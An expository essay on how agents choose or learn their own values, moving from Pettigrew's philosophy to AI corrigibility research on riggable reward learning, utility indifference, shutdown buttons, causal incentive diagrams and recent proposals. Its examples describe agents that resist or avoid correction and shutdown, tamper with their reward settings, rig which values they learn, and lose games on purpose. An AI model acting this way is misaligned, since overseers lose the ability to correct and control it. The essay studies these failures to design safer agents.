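An agent might choose her values according to which ones she would like to have. Giang values seriousness and cares nothing for frivolity, but he wishes he cared about it a little. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, he will probably come to share her better balance between the two. He has a utility function over utility functions, and by that function he should see more of her.

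This works for Giang if his wish about his own values is stable. But someone who prefers a life without children, and is content with that preference, may become a parent who prefers parenthood and is equally content with that. To choose between these two attitudes, she would need a third level of utilities, and if that changed too, a fourth. Pettigrew also denies that higher levels have special authority. Suppose someone believes it is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. He has to revise something, but he could give up either opinion. Giang could likewise resolve his conflict by dropping his wish to be less serious.

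Choosing the weights in a mixture leads to the same regress. If Aneri judges the weights by her present values, every *w* below 0.6 gives her a job worth 7 and every *w* above it gives her a job worth 4. She will choose a weight below 0.6, so her present values determine which job she gets before she uses the average.

Judging by present values stops the regress because the agent already has those values when the question comes up and does not have to choose them. The drawback is that they are decisive only because she holds them at the time, so Fernando's values are decisive now and his opposite values will be decisive when he retires. An agent with bad values also has no reason to give them up unless, like Giang, she already wants to. Judging by installed values does not stop the regress, since someone still has to decide how the police officer's 10 compares with the conservation officer's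 8.

Pettigrew's average stops the regress only if something other than the agent's values fixes the weights. He thinks we may owe duties to our other selves, and these could fix the weights, but then a theory of rational choice needs a theory of what people owe themselves over time. If those duties permit a range of weights that includes 0.6, Aneri may take either job. In the model of Bernheim and colleagues, λ is normally a given trait. When the agent can choose her next λ, she uses her current λ to choose it, so the regress ends with a trait she never chose.

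On another view, there is a single correct utility function, and people's values are their best estimates of it. An agent could then judge a choice by that function rather than by the values of any of her past, present or future selves. Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who at 20 is deciding whether to become a soldier. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is objectively worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By 30, whether or not she enlists, she will be 90% confident of one answer or the other, and is equally likely to value it at 8.2 or 1.8. The average of these is 5, which matches her present value. Her values change as they would if she were learning the correct ones from evidence, so she has no conflict between her present and future values to settle.

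Fernando cannot reason this way, because he knows which way his opinion will move. If his later opinion is better informed, he should adopt it now. But he may regard the change as a distortion. Pettigrew compares him to someone who has just taken magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be almost certain he is floating in outer space, which is no reason to start believing it now. Pettigrew's intuition is that Fernando should rely on his current beliefs about what is valuable, which makes his present self the judge again. Pettigrew rejects the position anyway, because it requires an objectivism about value that he finds extreme and implausible.

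## Learning one's values without steering what is learned

An agent may not yet know which utility function it should serve, so it has to learn this by asking people or watching what they do. Effie would learn as much about the worth of a soldier's life whether or not she enlisted. Other agents can affect what they learn, and they have a reason to do so if they score themselves by whatever values they end up with.

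Suppose an agent must adopt one of two utility functions, V1 or V2, by asking an adviser and accepting the answer. Adviser A names V1 with probability 0.9 and V2 with probability 0.1. Adviser B names V1 with probability 0.1 and V2 with probability 0.9. The agent can then reach a utility of 10 if it has adopted V1, but only 6 if it has adopted V2:

- Asking A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.
- Asking B is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

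The agent asks A, and would give up as much as 3.2 in expected utility to do so. It prefers A because A will probably give it values that are easier to satisfy, though it has no evidence that A is the better judge of what it should value. As with Aneri's jobs, the result also depends on a common scale. If we double the numbers in V2, asking A is worth 10.2 and asking B 11.8, so the agent asks B.

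The choice of adviser changes the probability of V1 from 0.1 to 0.9, which violates the independence requirement. Like becoming a parent, choosing an adviser helps determine the agent's later values.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their values while acting on them. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. The banker's utility function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1.

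They define two properties of a learning process. Here, a history is the complete record of the agent's acts and observations, and an environment is whatever determines how likely each observation is after each act.

- A process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the expected utility function, which is the average of the functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities. This must hold from every point in the history onwards. The two-adviser process is riggable, because the average is 0.9 V1 + 0.1 V2 if the agent asks A and 0.1 V1 + 0.9 V2 if it asks B.
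- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only learns about an environment that already settles its values, or at least their probabilities. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(V given *e*) for each utility function V and environment *e*, such that P(V given *h*) = Σ P(V given *e*) × P(*e* given *h*) for every history *h*, where the sum runs over the environments.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable:

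1. Under a policy π, the probability of learning V is Σ P(*h* given π) × P(V given *h*), summed over the histories.
2. If the process is uninfluenceable, we can replace P(V given *h*) with Σ P(V given *e*) × P(*e* given *h*).
3. The policy affects which histories are likely, but once we know the history, it tells us nothing more about the environment. So P(*e* given *h*) is the same for every policy.
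4. Averaged over all the histories a policy might produce, the agent's later probability for an environment equals its present probability P(*e*).
5. The probability of learning V is therefore Σ P(V given *e*) × P(*e*), which does not mention the policy. Since this holds for every V, no policy changes the expected utility function.

The same process can have different properties depending on what the child believes about the parents:

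| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the second case, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that the banker's values are right if it asked the mother, or that the doctor's are if it asked the father, and no fixed fact about the family could make both conclusions true.

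An agent can exploit a learning process that is unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play white in a chess game if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. By default, it will want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because it is easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

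The swap even meets the independence requirement as stated for uncertain values, since it leaves the probability of each utility function at one half. But it changes which values go with which side of the board. The requirement therefore needs to be stronger when an agent's values are correlated with its situation. Supposing an act must also leave that correlation unchanged, unless the act changes the situation itself.

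The converse of the proof holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected utility function after every history, so that the agent behaves in the same way. To do this, they may have to enlarge the set of environments to include every deterministic one, and to use new utility functions. In the second case in the table, they assign these functions:

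| What the parents would say | Utility function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first and third functions equals the banker's function. But neither parent would recommend the first function, which assigns negative value to success as a doctor. The theorem also applies to the chess player, so an agent can behave as if its learning were uninfluenceable and still lose on purpose.

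A riggable process can lead an agent to waste utility. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers utility by 1 under either utility function. The child still asks the mother, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father, even though asking her is worse by both the banker's values and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every utility function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a choice if we relabel the utility functions suitably.

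### Adopting what A would have said

The two-adviser agent can avoid the problem by adopting whatever A would have said if asked, no matter whom it asks. The probability of V1 is then 0.9 for both choices. If the agent can find out A's answer either way, perhaps because A has written it down, both choices are worth 9.6 and the gain of 3.2 disappears.

If asking B reveals nothing about A's answer, the agent has to guess. Suppose serving the wrong utility function is worth 0. The agent's best guess is V1, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so asking A is still better by 0.6. This gain comes from finding out what the agent's values are. We can confirm this by making B's answer the standard instead. The agent then gets 6.4 if it asks B, and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if it asks A and guesses V2. It therefore asks B, even though B will probably name the values that are harder to satisfy.

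Armstrong and colleagues generalise this repair to any learning process. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent adopts the values it would have learned by following that policy. The environment and the default policy settle these values, so the process is uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had it never been turned on, it gains nothing by writing its own message.

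They tested the repair in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears and gives each career equal weight until it asks. The repaired agent adopts what the mother would say. After training, the agents behaved as follows, with both scored by the mother's answer:

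| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Repaired agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it does not know on what | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

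In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves on a question whose answer it already knows, because its values change only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids hearing the answer. By its own mixed values, taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

### Is the repair counterlogical?

If the agent asks B, the repair defines the agent's values by what A would have said if the agent had asked A. This counterfactual need not be a counterlogical. Somebody else could have asked A the same question, and the people with the envelope could have left the machine off. Neither supposition requires a fixed program to return an output it does not return.

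People can also gather evidence about this kind of counterfactual. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can learn to estimate what its user would have said if the same stable causes operate in the actual and imagined cases. If A has answered similar questions before, those answers are evidence. But nobody has made a comparable observation of a program that returns "ten" returning "five" on the same input.

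The supposition can become counterlogical if A responds to the agent's code. Suppose A reads the program, works out whom it will ask, and names V1 only if the program will ask A. If the program asks B, then to ask what A would have said if this program had asked A, we must suppose that the program returned something else. We could instead imagine replacing it with a default program, but A would then be responding to a different program, as in the prisoner's dilemma with altered copies.

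Even with the repair, an agent comparing A with B must suppose that it asks the one it will not ask. The repair only ensures that its values stay the same under that supposition. Someone must also choose the default policy and, as Armstrong and colleagues note, define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

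Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a related drawback using the example of a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to customers who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A person checks 1% of customers and penalises the robot for mistakes. The robot expects a reward of about 0.50 per customer if it judges each one honestly, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband. The repair bases its reward for each drink on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity. The robot then serves only customers it believes are old enough, but the actual wristband no longer controls the reward, so staff can't use wristbands to change what the robot aims at.

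### Utility indifference

Another approach lets people change an agent's values and compensates the agent for the utility it loses. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) adjusts a utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not some event occurs. In the two-adviser example, we could add 4 to the agent's utility whenever it adopts V2. It then gets 10 with either set of values, so asking either adviser is worth 10. The agent has no reason to seek easier values, but it also has no reason to find out which values are right. Under the counterfactual repair, by contrast, it would give up as much as 0.6 in utility to hear A's answer.

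Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three demands on a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. The AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent people from using it, and should not want to cause its use. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, test the method on a button that should make an agent shut down. Let N be its normal utility function and S one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If someone does, it gets S plus the compensation

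E(N given no press) − E(S given a press),

where both expectations depend on the agent's earlier act. The agent does shut down when someone presses the button, and it will not pay anything to change the probability of a press. Before then, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and is certain that nobody will press the button. This causes two problems.

First, the agent will not give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machinery. It will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If the machines fail to stop, S falls, but the compensation rises by the same amount.

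Second, the agent may arrange for someone or something to press the button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 by N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation formula values building the arm at 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin.

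Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help, but leave the details to later work. In this example, intervention does remove the gain from building the arm. If we set the button to "unpressed" and cut it off from the arm, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But the intervention would not make the agent care whether the machinery stops.

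Armstrong's correction is also undefined if the agent already knows how the event will turn out, because it requires the average utility of an outcome with probability zero, which is 0/0 again. He recommends tying the correction to something unpredictable, such as a quantum measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the compensation without expecting to gain or lose anything, so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggest making the compensation very slightly too large. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent whatever utility it expects on reaching the button. This may not stop the agent from taking a route that avoids the button.

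### Tracing the reason to interfere

Causal graphs can show where an agent might gain by changing its own objective. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which mark some nodes as the agent's decisions and others as the utilities it maximises. An agent can have a reason to control something as a means to utility only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its utility. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this an instrumental control incentive and distinguishes it from an impact incentive, which also covers side effects. In the two-adviser example, the path is:

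choice of adviser → values → utility

The counterfactual repair deletes the first arrow. The choice of adviser still affects what the agent hears, which affects what it does later. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the answers is to make them more informative. This can still be dangerous, since an agent might forcibly interrogate someone to find out what they want.

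One comparison of several designs uses a grid where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. A faulty program rewards it for rocks instead. The user corrects the fault if the agent passes by, and the agent can also reach the settings and change them itself.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward the program gives at each moment | Changes the settings to reward both, and collects rocks and diamonds |
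| Its current utility function, allowing for how a correction would change its later acts | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current utility function, planning as if its later acts would still serve it | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| The utility function the user intends, which it learns from the user | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
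| The utility function the user would have set if it had followed a harmless default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third agents both judge by their present values and differ only in what they assume about their later choices. Judging by present values can give an agent a reason to stop others from correcting those values. The third agent avoids this by planning on the false assumption that its later self will keep collecting rocks.

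These results assume, among other things, that the agent's utility function affects the world only through the agent's acts. If others can see the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The fourth agent also depends on its designer's account of how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended utility function directly, so it can't check that account against data.

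### Recent proposals

*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to an agent that looks only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises its total reward, has a reason to control all future states and rewards. The one-step agent has no reason to control later states or rewards, but it still has a reason to control the next state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

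Like the repair with the two advisers, the method of Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, scores an agent by something that need not happen. It works in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any change to its goal at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort preventing one.
2. Score each act by how well the agent predicts its original goal would do if it took that act and refused all changes, whether or not it does refuse.
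3. Add a small bonus for accepting changes.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a request to shut down on the way. It could take a detour to disable these requests, but the detour takes time and doesn't benefit an agent that can refuse them, so the direct route scores higher. The bonus then makes it best to take the direct route and accept any request. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on the agent's having that goal, and reports that it produced the intended behaviour in grid experiments. Merely describing the new goal in the prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a shutdown.

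The agent accepts corrections but has no reason to seek them, because it scores every act as if it would keep its present goal. If it already had V1, it would not accept any loss to find out whether A would have named V2. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage the agent from preventing changes when it can do so without loss.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies the case where people's values change and an AI can influence them. It compares eight ways to define the AI's objective, each of which either may allow undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical. Defining the AI's values by what a person would have said without its influence is also harder here, because the person may have changed for good reasons in the meantime.

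*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as one more part of the environment to shape if they stand between it and its goal. The path test does not establish this by itself. As Everitt and colleagues stress, the test can rule out a reason to interfere when the diagram has no path, but finding a path shows only that there could be one. In the two-adviser example, the path exists whatever the payoffs are, yet an agent that could satisfy V1 and V2 equally well would gain nothing by choosing its adviser.
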